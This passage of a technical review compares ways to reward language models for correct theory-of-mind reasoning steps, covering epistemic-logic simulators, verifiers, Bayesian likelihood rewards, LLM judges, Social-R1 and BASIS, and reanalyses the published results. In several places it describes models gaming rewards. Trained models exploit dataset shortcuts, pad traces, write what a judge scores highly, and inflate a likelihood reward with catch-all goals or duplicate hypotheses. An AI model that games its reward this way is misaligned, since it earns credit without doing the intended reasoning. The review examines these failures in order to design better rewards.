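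These accuracies give a minimum for the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct after the change. On OpenToM, the trace-writing model was right on 89.14% of the original stories and wrong on 18.76% of the altered ones. Even if every one of those errors fell on a story it had first got right, it answered both versions correctly in 70.38% of the pairs, which is 79% of its original successes. The minimum for the fine-tuned model is 59%. Some errors are due to edits that left the right answer unclear, but that applies to both models. The fine-tuned model had probably picked up cues in OpenToM that the audit missed.

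Zhong and colleagues attribute the reversal between their results and those of Lu and colleagues largely to shortcuts. This is plausible, and their own ExploreToM experiment supports it, because the methods ranked differently when the dataset changed but the training set-up didn't. But ExploreToM and OpenToM also differ in other ways. For example, only OpenToM has questions about attitudes and consequences. A cleaner test would compare training on one dataset with and without its shortcuts, keeping everything else the same.

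Lu and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, whereas Zhong and colleagues used a higher rate for reinforcement learning. Rates for the two methods aren't directly comparable, and Zhong and colleagues' fine-tuning was strong enough to reach 96% on ExploreToM. Still, some of their 6-point gain on OpenToM might disappear if someone optimized the fine-tuning settings as carefully as possible.

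Current evidence suggests that what models learn from an outcome reward depends heavily on the questions. When a shortcut gives the answer, models reach high accuracy with poor reasoning traces or none, and reinforcement learning has no advantage over fine-tuning on answers. On the datasets where the audit found no shortcut, the same kind of reward led to better answers and higher-rated traces, with the largest gains on second-order and attitude questions.

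It is unclear how much of that gain needs reinforcement learning. The main comparison changes two things at once, because the fine-tuned model answers directly while the model trained with reinforcement learning writes a trace first. Reinforcement learning without a trace did no better overall than fine-tuning, so the training method alone doesn't explain the gain. Zhong and colleagues didn't test a model fine-tuned on written traces, which might match or beat reinforcement learning. They left it out because it would need much richer supervision than the other methods, with a person or a stronger model writing out correct steps for every training question.

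## Where can correct labels for belief-tracking steps come from?

With a process reward, the model writes the steps and something else judges them, so nobody has to write out correct steps. The judgement can come from a program that simulates the story, from how well a stated belief explains what a person does, from another language model, or from a check on the form of the trace.

### Simulating the story with dynamic epistemic logic

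Dynamic epistemic logic is a formal method for working out how events change people's beliefs. For the key story, it gives the same answers as the tables, but it handles any depth of nesting without a new column for each nested belief. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016) uses this logic as a model of theory of mind because it covers events that change the world, such as moving a key, as well as events that only change beliefs.

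The logic starts from possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way the facts could be. Only the key's location matters here, so there is a drawer world, a box world and a bag world, and one of them is actual. For each person, arrows lead from a world to every world that the person would consider possible there. Someone who can't tell two worlds apart has arrows to both. A person believes a statement if it is true in every world their arrows lead to:

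$$w \models B_a\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad v \models \varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ with } w R_a v.$$

$B_a\varphi$ means that person $a$ believes $\varphi$, and $w R_a v$ means that $a$ has an arrow from $w$ to $v$. Before Clara comes in, she has arrows to all three worlds and so has no belief about where the key is. We can find out what Ben thinks Anna thinks by starting in the actual world, following Ben's arrows, and then following Anna's arrows from each world they reach.

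An event model lists the events that may have happened. It also has arrows, which show what each person would think had happened. Each event has a precondition, which determines when it can occur, and a postcondition, which determines what it changes. The product update pairs each old world with each event that could occur in it, and each pair becomes a new world. A person has an arrow from one pair to another if they have an arrow between the two old worlds and one between the two events.

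In version 2 of the key story, Anna leaves first, Ben moves the key to the box and leaves, and Clara moves it to the bag. At the start there is only the drawer world, and both Anna's and Ben's arrows lead from it back to itself. Anna's departure changes nothing about the key. When Ben moves it, the event model contains two events, "Ben moves the key" and "nothing happens". Ben's arrow from the move leads back to the move, because he knows what he did, and Anna's leads to "nothing happens", because she is out of the room. After the update there are two worlds, the drawer world and the actual world, where the key is in the box. Ben's arrow from the actual world leads back to it, while Anna's leads to the drawer world.

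Ben then leaves, and Clara moves the key to the bag. This time Anna and Ben both have arrows from the move to "nothing happens". Two worlds and two events make four pairs, but the pair in which Clara takes the key from the drawer can't be reached from the actual world by following arrows, so we can drop it. Three worlds remain, though representing Clara's own beliefs would require more.

| World | Anna's arrow leads to | Ben's arrow leads to |
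|---|---|---|
| Key in the bag (actual) | drawer world | box world |
| Key in the box | drawer world | box world |
| Key in the drawer | drawer world | drawer world |

Anna thinks the key is in the drawer, and Ben thinks it is in the box. To find out what Ben thinks Anna thinks, we follow his arrow to the box world and then hers from there to the drawer world, so the answer is "drawer". The answer is also "drawer" in version 1, but there Ben's arrow leads to the drawer world and Anna's arrow from there leads back to the same world. A simulator can therefore reject a false account of Anna's belief even when the account ends in the right answer.

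A badly written event description can produce wrong labels. Suppose Anna comes back and finds the key in the bag, and the programmer has made "the key is in the bag" a precondition of this event. Anna considers only the drawer world possible, and the event can't occur there, so after the update she has no arrows. By the definition above, she then believes every statement, because she considers no world possible where it is false. A programmer who notices the problem can fix it by making the event set the key's location in every world.

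### From simulated labels to a verifier

In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used such a simulator to train a verifier, a model that scores belief-tracking steps. They produced 20,000 questions with the Hi-ToM generator and had GPT-4o-mini write a trace for each. GPT-4o-mini made enough mistakes to supply both right and wrong steps. The prompt asked for one step per line of the story. Each step repeats the line, explains its effect on beliefs, and ends with the belief the question asks about, for example that Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is in the green bucket. The simulator also computes this belief after each line, and a step is labelled correct if the two match. The label therefore applies only to the location at the end of the step, not to the explanation before it.

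The verifier is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For each step $s_i$ it outputs a score $f(s_i)$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises the usual loss for a yes-or-no classification,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \left[\,y_i \log f(s_i) + (1-y_i)\log\bigl(1-f(s_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. This took less than three hours on a single GPU.

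A verifier is useful even when a simulator exists, because the simulator needs the story as a list of formal events. The verifier works on ordinary text, so it can score traces for stories that nobody has formalised. But for reinforcement learning on generated stories, the simulator could supply the reward directly.

DEL-ToM selects among traces at answer time instead of using reinforcement learning, so the model that writes them never changes. In its main form, the model writes up to 1,024 complete traces for a question and the verifier scores every step. A trace's overall score can be the score of its last step, the lowest score, the average or the product. Suppose one trace has step scores of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.95, and another has 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The first trace scores higher by last step (0.95 against 0.6) and by average (0.70 against 0.67), although its middle step is probably wrong.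 The second scores higher by minimum and by product, and Wu and colleagues recommend one of these two. To choose the final answer, they add up the scores of all traces that give the same answer and take the answer with the highest total.

A second form, beam search, applies the verifier while the model is still writing. The model proposes several possible next steps for each partial trace, and the search keeps only the partial traces whose last steps the verifier scores highest.

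| Accuracy on Hi-ToM (%) | One trace, all orders | Selected, all orders | One trace, 4th order | Selected, 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 75.1 | 84.5 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 64.5 | 47.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 44.3 | 60.0 | 34.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4 | 81.0 | 36.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1 | 60.9 | 29.2 | 58.3 |

All five models gained 9 to 34 points. With beam search, Qwen3 8B rose from 60.4% to 87.0% overall, although its accuracy on questions about where the object really is fell from 96.5% to 80.0%. Sampling more traces and taking the most common answer did not help, so the verifier's scores matter, not just the extra attempts. Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to the dynamic, social nature of theory of mind. A simpler explanation is that when a model makes the same mistake in most of its traces, the most common answer is wrong too.

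Some of these gains may be overstated. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best of the four scoring rules for each instance, and if they used the correct answers to decide which rule was best, the selected scores are inflated. The test also seems small. For every model except Llama 3.2 1B, the selected accuracies are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 questions per order and a margin of error of up to about 15 points for each order. The 34-point average gain for Llama 3.2 3B is well beyond that margin.

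The verifier also helped on human-written false-belief stories and true-belief controls that it hadn't been trained on. Qwen3 8B rose from 84.8% to 88.8%, the 4B model from 84.4% to 89.4%, and the 1.7B model from 18.1% to 40.6%. The 0.6B model gained 6.5 points on average but lost 2 points on the false-belief stories.

Wu and colleagues prefer selection to GRPO partly because GRPO can harm other skills, such as school mathematics. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, however, fine-tuning on answers caused most of that harm. Wu and colleagues' stronger argument is that one verifier works for many models, whereas GRPO has to train each model separately. But selection needs hundreds of traces for every new question, while a trained model needs one.

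### What the simulated labels take for granted

The labels that Wu and colleagues call noise-free follow exactly from their rules, but some of the rules are debatable, as the worked example in their prompt illustrates. Chloe moves some celery to a green bucket and leaves the room. Liam then moves it to a red bathtub and leaves, and Owen leaves later. When everyone meets again in another room, Liam announces that the celery is in a white bathtub. The question is where Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is.

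According to the prompt, speakers expect others to believe them, and listeners believe a speaker who left after they did. Chloe left before Liam, so she believes him, and he expects her to. Owen heard the announcement and could work this out, so the answer would be "white bathtub". The prompt's answer is "green bucket", because a further rule limits public claims to first- and second-order beliefs. A simulator has to include that exception to match the prompt's answer, and a reward based on that simulator would penalize a model for reasoning more carefully about Owen.

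Labels for neighbouring steps also depend on each other. If a trace of the 16-line example wrongly follows the celery to the red bathtub at line 8 and repeats that location to the end, that one mistake makes nine steps wrong. A reward that counts right steps would penalize it nine times as heavily as a mistake in the last line, even though both lead to a wrong answer.

### Beliefs that explain behaviour

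When nobody can write down the rules of a situation, what people do may still be evidence of what they think. Suppose that after version 2 Ben comes back for the key and walks to the box. One hypothesis is that he thinks the key is in the box, and another is that he thinks it is in the drawer. If he would walk to the box with probability 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, and both were equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 afterwards. In general,

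$$P(m \mid s, a) \propto P(a \mid m, s)\,P(m),$$

where $m$ is a mental state, $s$ the situation and $a$ the person's actions. The first factor on the right is the likelihood of the actions, and the second is the prior, which is how plausible the mental state was before anyone saw them. Psychologists call this approach inverse planning, because it reasons backwards from actions to the beliefs and goals behind them.

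*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea at answer time with a method called Thought Tracing. A language model first separates the character's actions from the rest of the story and infers what the character perceived. It then writes four hypotheses about the character's thoughts and extends each one as the story goes on. Whenever the character acts, the model rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six phrases that range from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". These ratings become the hypotheses' weights. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the method draws a new set of four in proportion to the weights, so unlikely hypotheses tend to disappear. The model then writes a weighted summary for each point in the story and reads it together with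 the story when it answers the question.

The method needs no correct answers and no training. On a reworded version of ToMi, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.5% to 76.0%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary step-by-step prompting, and three other models gained 14 to 20 points. But most of this gain doesn't seem to come from weighing actions. Giving all the hypotheses equal weight lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points for the three models tested on this dataset, while leaving out the inference about what the character perceived lowered it by 13 to 20. This makes sense because characters in false-belief stories often do nothing after the object has moved. In version 2, Anna never acts on her belief about the key, so her behaviour can't provide a label for it.

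Kim and colleagues also found that when someone searching a house keeps seeing an object without picking it up, the models tend to conclude that the person wants it. The opposite is more likely, because the person would otherwise have taken it. The quality of the likelihood ratings depends on how well the rater understands people's behavior. This error is reflected in accuracy on MMToM, where people search for things at home. With Thought Tracing alone, all four models improved on questions about beliefs, by 4 to 10 points, and got worse on questions about goals, by 2 to 15 points.

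### Turning the likelihood into a reward

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, use the same principle for training. The model sees what a person has done so far and proposes $N$ hypotheses $m_1, \dots, m_N$ about their mental state, with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_N$ that add up to 1. The reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\bigl[\log P(a \mid m_i, s) + \log P(m_i)\bigr] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i.$$

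The first sum rewards hypotheses that are plausible and make the observed actions likely. The second term is the entropy of the probabilities, which is larger when the model spreads them more evenly. In the example with Ben, each hypothesis has a prior of 0.5, and the rewards are as follows.

| Probabilities for "box" and "drawer" | Fit and prior | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |
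| 0.8 and 0.2 | −1.19 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −1.61 | 0.69 | −0.92 |

Probabilities that exactly match those from Bayes' rule get the highest score. Without the entropy term, complete certainty would score highest. GRPO then trains the model on groups of 32 responses, and nobody has to label what the person was thinking.

In a simple grid world, where a simulated person moves coloured blocks, a planning program supplies the likelihoods. In household scenes, a separate language model with 235 billion parameters, running on four dedicated GPUs, supplies both the likelihoods and the priors. The reward in these scenes therefore depends on another model's judgement, though that model only has to rate how well a mental state fits the behaviour.

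The models improved a great deal on MMToM. The table compares MindZero with Thought Tracing and AutoToM (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which automatically builds a model of the agent for each problem.

| Accuracy on MMToM (%) | Untrained | Thought Tracing | AutoToM | MindZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 44.3 | 54.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.8 | 43.5 | 51.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.8 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 72.7 |

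MindZero also used 5 to 14 times less computation per question than AutoToM with the same models. AutoToM reached 80.2% with Gemini 3 Flash, so the trained small models didn't beat every alternative. The questions have two options, and the untrained models scored below chance, so part of the gain probably comes from learning to handle the task. In the grid world, the 4B model's score rose from 37.7% to 95.0%. The simulated person there also follows a planner, so the likelihoods probably match the behaviour unusually well.

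For comparison, Zhong and colleagues reached 83.30% on MMToM by rewarding correct answers. Their model and inputs were different, so the gap of 6 to 11 points is only a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model loses when trained without an answer key.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the inferred goals helped an assistant with household tasks. With Qwen3 4B, training raised the speed-up from 2.3% to 19.1%. The speed-up fell to 17.0% without the prior, to 10.3% with only one hypothesis, and to 5.2% without the entropy term. In a study with 12 people, the speed-up was 2.6% before training and 19.7% after.

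The likelihood is easy to exploit on its own. Zhang and colleagues note that a goal that includes every item in the house makes almost any action likely, and they rely on the prior to penalise it. Duplicate hypotheses can also inflate the reward. In the example, if the model proposes "box" twice and gives each copy a probability of 0.5, the formula adds the entropy of an even split even though the model hasn't considered an alternative, and the reward rises to −0.22. An implementation therefore has to merge or reject duplicates, which is easy for goals in a fixed format but harder for free text.

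Other errors remain even with distinct hypotheses. If the box also holds a pair of scissors, "Ben wants the scissors" explains his walk as well as "Ben thinks the key is in the box", and only the prior or his next action can distinguish the two. MindZero also doesn't model what one person thinks another thinks, so it can't yet help with second-order questions. In its question-answering tests, the hypothesis is the answer itself, so the likelihood replaces the answer key. Those tests don't show whether the likelihood could label the steps of a longer trace.

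### A language model as judge

Another model can act as a judge, reading the story and the trace and marking each step as right or wrong. This works for any mental state that a story can describe, and it doesn't need formal events or observed actions. But it is expensive during reinforcement learning. A judge would have had to read about 100,000 traces in each of Lu and colleagues' training runs. A common way to save money is to collect judgements on a smaller set of traces and train a reward model to imitate them. Social-R1, a training method covered in the next section, uses both a judge and a reward model. DEL-ToM's verifier is also a reward model, but its labels come from a simulator.

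A judge that isn't shown the correct answer has to work out the beliefs itself, and it may fail on the same stories as the model being trained. Lu and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the correct answer when it rated their traces, but a judge that has the answer may accept any steps that lead to it. Of the four sampled traces for version 1 of the key story, two ended in the correct answer, "drawer", one of them after a false step about Anna. If the judge gives its step point to both, the totals are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the advantages are the same as under the outcome reward alone. The process reward then only adds compute, and it no longer gives any training signal on questions that the model always gets right.

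In a related method, researchers who train models for mathematics sometimes label a step correct if a model that continues from it can still reach the correct final answer. Wu and colleagues object that this encourages shortcuts, because a flawed step can still lead to a correct answer. The problem is probably worse for beliefs than for arithmetic. A wrong intermediate number will rarely produce the right total, but a false statement about Anna can easily lead to the right location, because the key has only been in three places.

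A better design would probably show the judge a table of beliefs where one exists, or ask it about one step at a time and hide the rest of the trace. Either change would make it harder for the judge to reason backwards from the answer. The judge would still make some errors consistently, like the one about objects a person keeps seeing, and training can teach a model to repeat them. A model can also learn to write what a judge scores highly, which a later section covers.

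### Checking only the form of the trace

The easiest check can be done without knowing whether a step is true. A belief has a holder, the person who has it, and a target, the thing or other belief it is about. In "Where does Ben think Anna thinks the key is?", Ben is the holder and Anna's belief about the key is the target. A program can take both from the question and search the trace for a statement about what Ben thinks Anna thinks. It could also check whether the trace covers the events in order. The role reward in the next section is a check of this kind.

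In Lu and colleagues' tomato story, such a check would have caught the 1.5B model's wrong answer, because the trace left out two of the four people in the question. But it would also have penalised the 3B model, which left one of them out of its conclusion and still answered correctly.

The name check also accepts false statements. "Ben thinks Anna thinks the key is in the box" names the right holder and target but is false in both versions of the story. A correct trace may fail because it uses pronouns where the program looks for names, as in "as far as he knows, she hasn't changed her mind." A model can pass by restating the question. Once all its responses do so, the check has no more effect under GRPO than a format reward that every response earns.

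### Which mental states each source covers

| Source of labels | Main cost | Beliefs about locations | Goals and intentions | Attitudes and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Writing rules and formal events | Exact under the rules, at any order | Only if someone writes them into the rules | Hardly |
| Fit to behaviour | Scoring each hypothesis with a planner or a large model | Only if the person acts on the belief | Well suited | Only if actions reveal them |
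| Language-model judge | Reading every trace | Yes, with the judge's errors | Yes, with the judge's errors | Yes, with the judge's errors |
| Structural check | Almost nothing | Holder and target only | Holder and target only | Holder and target only |

Simulation is the best source of labels for beliefs about locations, because once the rules are fixed, what a person saw determines what they believe. But attitudes depend on personality and preferences, and no accepted rule computes them from who was in which room. A programmer could invent such a rule, but the labels would then test whether the model had learned the programmer's assumptions about psychology. The private thoughts recorded in ToMATO could label steps about emotions and desires, if they match what the role-playing model later says.

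In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on OpenToM, a written trace helped most with second-order and attitude questions, but process rewards are difficult to apply to the attitude questions. Simulation can label the steps for many second-order questions. Attitude questions need a judge, whose mistakes are hard to measure because there are no exact labels to check its judgments against.

Hi-ToM, ToMi and ExploreToM are among the easiest datasets to simulate. Their stories follow simple rules, so a program can compute every belief and label it exactly. But all three failed Zhong and colleagues' audit for shortcuts, because simple rules often also let a model find the answer without working out most of those beliefs. The labels can still be used to reward correct steps, even if the model doesn't need those steps to answer.

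## Does rewarding the steps raise accuracy more than rewarding the answer alone?

A clean test would train the same model twice, changing only whether it is rewarded for correct steps as well as for the final answer. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind DEL-ToM, ran the closest experiment so far in *Social-R1*. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on a combination of five rewards, then repeated the training without some of them.

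### The five rewards in Social-R1

The steps follow four stages taken from psychology, where Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge described a similar sequence in 1994 to explain how children respond to other people. The model should first identify the social cues in the story, then interpret them, work out what the people want, and choose a response. In the key story, the model should identify in the first stage that Ben left before Anna moved the key, and infer in the second that Ben thinks Anna still believes the key is in the drawer. The third stage adds little to this story because nobody's goal affects the answer.

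The reward for a response is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot\bigl(2R_{\text{outcome}} + \tau\, w_t\,(R_{\text{structure}} + R_{\text{content}})\bigr)\cdot R_{\text{length}}, \qquad w_t = 1 + \gamma\,\frac{t}{T},$$

where $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the total number of steps, here 600. For the structure reward, GPT-4o reads the trace and judges whether it goes through the four stages in order. A separate reward model scores whether the content of the stages is right. Since $w_t$ grows during training, the answer counts for relatively more at first and the steps for more later on.

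The reward that perfect steps add depends on $\tau$ and $\gamma$, and Wu and colleagues don't give their values with the formula. They also use $\tau$ for a threshold of 0.1 in the length reward. If $\tau$ is 0.1 here too, perfect steps add only 0.2 at the start of training, compared with 2 for a right answer. The steps would then matter mainly for questions on which the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong.

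If $\tau$ is 1, perfect steps add as much reward as a right answer from the start. Suppose that all four sampled traces for version 1 of the key story follow the stages in order, and that the content reward is 1 for right steps and 0 for wrong ones. With the right answer, the reward is 4 for right steps (an advantage of about +1.34) and 3 for wrong steps (+0.45). With a wrong answer, it is 2 for right steps (−0.45) and 1 for wrong steps (−1.34). Training therefore still encourages the false story about Anna, though less than the correct one.

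The length reward is the least obvious part of the formula. It is

$$R_{\text{length}} = R_{\text{repetition}}\cdot\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-400}{50}\right)\cdot\sigma\!\left(\frac{2500-L}{50}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $L$ is the length of the trace, presumably in tokens. The repetition factor is 1 as long as no more than 10% of the trace repeats itself, and falls to about 0.2 at 30%. The other two factors keep the length between roughly 400 and 2,500. A trace with a length of 600 keeps 98% of its reward, one of 400 keeps half, and one of 300 keeps 12%.

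Because this reward multiplies all the others, it can outweigh them. If the first of the four traces above had a length of 300, its reward would fall from 4 to about 0.48, the lowest of the four, and training would discourage the only response that is right throughout. The floor on length prevents the collapse that Lu and colleagues saw in their small models, but it also makes a model trained on the full reward differ from one trained on answers in more than the correctness of its steps.

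### How the content reward learned to judge steps

To train the content reward model, Wu and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o3 each story with its correct answer and had it write reference reasoning for the four stages. They then sampled six traces per question from each of ten checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, for a total of 42,000 traces. GPT-5 compared each trace with the reference and scored it from 0 to 1. Under its instructions, a trace that misread the cues could get at most 0.2, regardless of its later reasoning, and one that misjudged someone's mental state could get at most 0.5.

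From these scores they built 20,000 pairs of a better and a worse trace, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score the better one higher. In three of the five kinds of pair, both traces reach the right answer but differ in the quality of their steps. Such pairs are needed to teach the model to tell the correct account of the key story from the false one that also ends in "drawer". In the fourth kind, only the better trace has the right answer. In the fifth, the better trace is a short one from late in training and the worse is a long one from early in training. The "content" reward therefore also favours right answers and short traces, and little in its training teaches the model to score good steps highly when they end in a wrong answer.

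The reward model agreed with the intended preference on 89.2% of 2,000 new pairs, and with expert annotators on 87.5% of another 200. The first figure is weak evidence about whether the steps are true, because Wu and colleagues made the new pairs in the same way as the training pairs, including the preference for short traces. The agreement with experts is more informative, though the reward model still disagreed with them on one pair in eight.

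Errors in the answer key can also carry over into the references. In one example, Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums and historic districts. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the question is where she most likely invites him to go. The answer key has a museum and heritage tour as the correct answer, although nothing in the story indicates what Ethan likes. If this question was among the training items, o3 had to find reasons for the museum, and the content reward then favoured traces that gave similar reasons.

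### What the full reward added

The questions come from ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 multiple-choice items that Wu and colleagues wrote to resist shortcuts. They trained on 700 of the items and kept 100 for testing. Only 186 of the 800 are about beliefs. The largest group, 243, is about intentions, and the rest cover emotions, knowledge, desires and non-literal language such as white lies and sarcasm. Human experts answered 89% correctly, compared with 61% for DeepSeek-R1 and 56% for GPT-5.

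The seven other test sets are ToMBench (an existing public benchmark of the same six abilities), Hi-ToM, SimpleToM, SocialIQA (everyday social common sense), EmoBench (emotions), MotiveBench (people's motives) and TactfulToM (white lies).

| Accuracy (%) | 4B, outcome reward only | 4B, full reward | 8B, outcome reward only | 8B, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 59.29 | 65.74 | 68.50 | 68.81 |
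| ToMBench-Hard | 39.46 | 48.46 | 50.42 | 62.79 |
| SocialIQA | 73.18 | 75.08 | 77.74 | 77.53 |
| SimpleToM | 89.63 | 92.85 | 94.33 | 96.75 |
| EmoBench | 64.22 | 68.04 | 69.68 | 70.10 |
| MotiveBench | 85.33 | 85.00 | 88.89 | 87.56 |
| Hi-ToM | 52.83 | 65.83 | 62.33 | 70.83 |
| TactfulToM | 42.65 | 49.36 | 48.60 | 50.79 |
| Average as reported | 63.32 | 68.80 | 70.04 | 72.70 |

Before training, average accuracy was 58.22% for the 4B model and 58.77% for the 8B model. Rewarding only the answer raised it by 5.1 and 11.3 points, respectively, and the full reward added another 5.5 and 2.7 points. The 8B model got most of its improvement from rewarding only the answer, while the 4B model gained about as much again from the full reward.

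The full reward did not help on MotiveBench at either model size, or on SocialIQA at 8B. On ToMBench and EmoBench, it raised the 8B model's accuracy by less than half a point. Most of the 8B gain comes from ToMBench-Hard and Hi-ToM, and the other six benchmarks rose by an average of only 0.6 points. The 4B model improved much more broadly, with an average gain of 3.6 points on those six.

The 12-point gain at 8B is uncertain because ToMBench-Hard has only 100 test questions. For two independent samples of that size, the margin of error on a difference is about 14 points, though it is somewhat smaller here because both models answered the same questions. If each question counted equally in a single run, the scores would be whole percentages, but they aren't. They may instead be averages over the six abilities, as ToMBench scores are. In that case, about six questions on non-literal language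 count as much as about 30 on intentions.

ToMBench's separate scores for beliefs are more relevant here, and the full reward lowered them for the 8B model but raised them for the 4B model. The 8B model answered 82.43% of belief questions correctly with the outcome reward and 77.78% with the full reward. Its accuracy on intentions rose from 75.00% to 84.62%, which hid the loss in the overall score. The 4B model answered 56.12% of belief questions correctly with the outcome reward and 73.58% with the full reward, compared with 75.06% before training. Training on answers alone had therefore made the 4B model worse at these questions, and the full reward prevented most of that loss.

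### Which part of the reward helped?

The full reward differs from the outcome reward in its content, structure and length rewards. Wu and colleagues also removed these three one at a time.

| Average accuracy over eight benchmarks (%) | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 68.80 | 72.70 |
| Without the length reward | 67.50 | 70.11 |
| Without the structure reward | 66.59 | 70.42 |
| Without the content reward | 65.16 | 70.16 |
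| Outcome reward only | 63.32 | 70.04 |

At 4B, removing the content reward lowers average accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for structure and 1.3 for length, as one would expect if correct steps were the main source of the gain. At 8B, removing any one of the three lowers the average to between 70.1% and 70.4%, close to the result with the outcome reward alone. Removing the length reward lowers it as much as removing the content reward, even though length has nothing to do with what anyone believes, so the 8B gain can't be credited to belief content alone.

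The rewards may work only in combination. Without the length reward, the 8B model's traces became about 250% longer. A model rewarded for its steps may pad them until the useful ones are hard to find, which would explain why the step rewards need a limit on length. It is harder to explain why rewarding correct content barely helps the 8B model unless GPT-4o also checks the order of the stages.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The eight scores for the full 8B model average 73.15%, not the published 72.70%, and the average without the content reward comes to 69.99%. The 4B and 8B models trained without the structure reward have identical scores in all six ToMBench categories, so one set is probably a copying error. If that 8B model scored about as well on ToMBench as the other 8B variants, its average would be near 70.9%. These inconsistencies don't change the pattern,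 but they make differences of a few tenths of a point meaningless.

Wu and colleagues don't report a model trained on the answer, format and length rewards together, which would show how much of the gain comes from the length reward. Removing the content reward from the full reward lowers accuracy by 3.6 points for the 4B model and 2.5 for the 8B model, and this is the best available estimate of what the content reward adds. It may still overstate the effect of correct steps, because the content reward also favours short traces and right answers.

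### A belief reward inside a larger sum

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards statements about beliefs in a more practical setting, where a user asks an assistant for help but the request rests on a false belief. In one example, a program fails because it can't find a package. The user thinks the package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it, but it is already installed in a different Python environment from the one the program is using. The assistant should infer what the user believes and then fix the real problem.

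They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO to write down the user's belief and a profile of the user (background, expertise and preferences) before proposing a solution. The reward is

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{belief}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{profile}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{solution}}.$$

These weights favour the intermediate statements. A response with a perfect belief and profile but a useless solution scores 0.6, while one with a perfect solution but nothing right about the user scores 0.5. If both are in the same group, GRPO gives the response with the useless solution the higher advantage.

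A language model wrote the characters' beliefs when it created the scenarios, so the correct answers are known for each one. In the tests, another model marked responses against yes-or-no criteria. The trained model did better on every measure. With ten turns of earlier conversation, its average score over four domains rose from 34.5 to 45.4 for beliefs and from 31.6 to 41.1 for solutions. One of the domains, misunderstandings about other cultures, was absent from the training data, and solution scores rose there too, by 9 points.

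But these results don't separate the effect of the belief reward from that of the solution reward. Ruan and colleagues compare the fully rewarded model only with the untrained one, so rewarding better solutions could have produced the whole improvement in solutions. They repeated the evaluation five times, which makes it unlikely that the gain comes from chance in generating the responses.

In another of their experiments, giving models the user's true belief and profile generally improved the solutions, while giving them a belief and profile from a different case made the solutions worse on average. Correct information about the user therefore seems to help a model that already has it, but this experiment doesn't show whether rewarding a model for working out that information leads to better solutions than rewarding the solutions directly.

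### Rewarding the right names

A less demanding approach checks only whose belief the model is reasoning about. Zhong and colleagues found that about half of their trained models' genuine mistakes involved losing track of the relevant person or object, for example by treating a second-order question as first order. They therefore asked the model to name the belief's holder and target at each order of the question. Here the target is a single person or thing, so the pairs for the second-order question about the key are Ben and Anna, then Anna and the key.

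With $\hat a_k$ and $\hat t_k$ for the holder and target that the model names at order $k$, and $a_k^\star$ and $t_k^\star$ for the correct ones, the extra reward is

$$R_{\text{role}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat a_k = a_k^\star \text{ and } \hat t_k = t_k^\star \text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, K,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $K$ is the order of the question. The total is this plus the format and answer rewards, each worth 1. There is no partial credit, since a mistake at any order can lead to the wrong answer.

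With the role reward, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 89.14% to 90.56% on OpenToM and from 90.00% to 91.92% on ToMATO. (In their text, Zhong and colleagues give the OpenToM gain as 1.12 points, but their accuracies differ by 1.42.) Both datasets passed the shortcut audit, so these gains are more interesting than similar ones on Hi-ToM would be. The model had little room to improve, and the role reward removed about one in eight of its errors on OpenToM and almost one in five on ToMATO.

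A technical change to the training algorithm can nevertheless raise accuracy about as much as the role reward does. When Zhong and colleagues replaced GRPO with a variant called DAPO and kept the ordinary rewards, accuracy reached 90.84% on OpenToM and 91.12% on ToMATO. Training with the role reward gave slightly lower accuracy on OpenToM and slightly higher accuracy on ToMATO.

It is also unclear whether the reward for correct names matters, because the model now has to write the names in separate tags too, which could by itself help it keep the people apart. A run that required the tags but accepted any names would test this. The model can earn the reward by copying the names from the question, so the reward can at most help it remember what it was asked.

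### Writing an if-then rule

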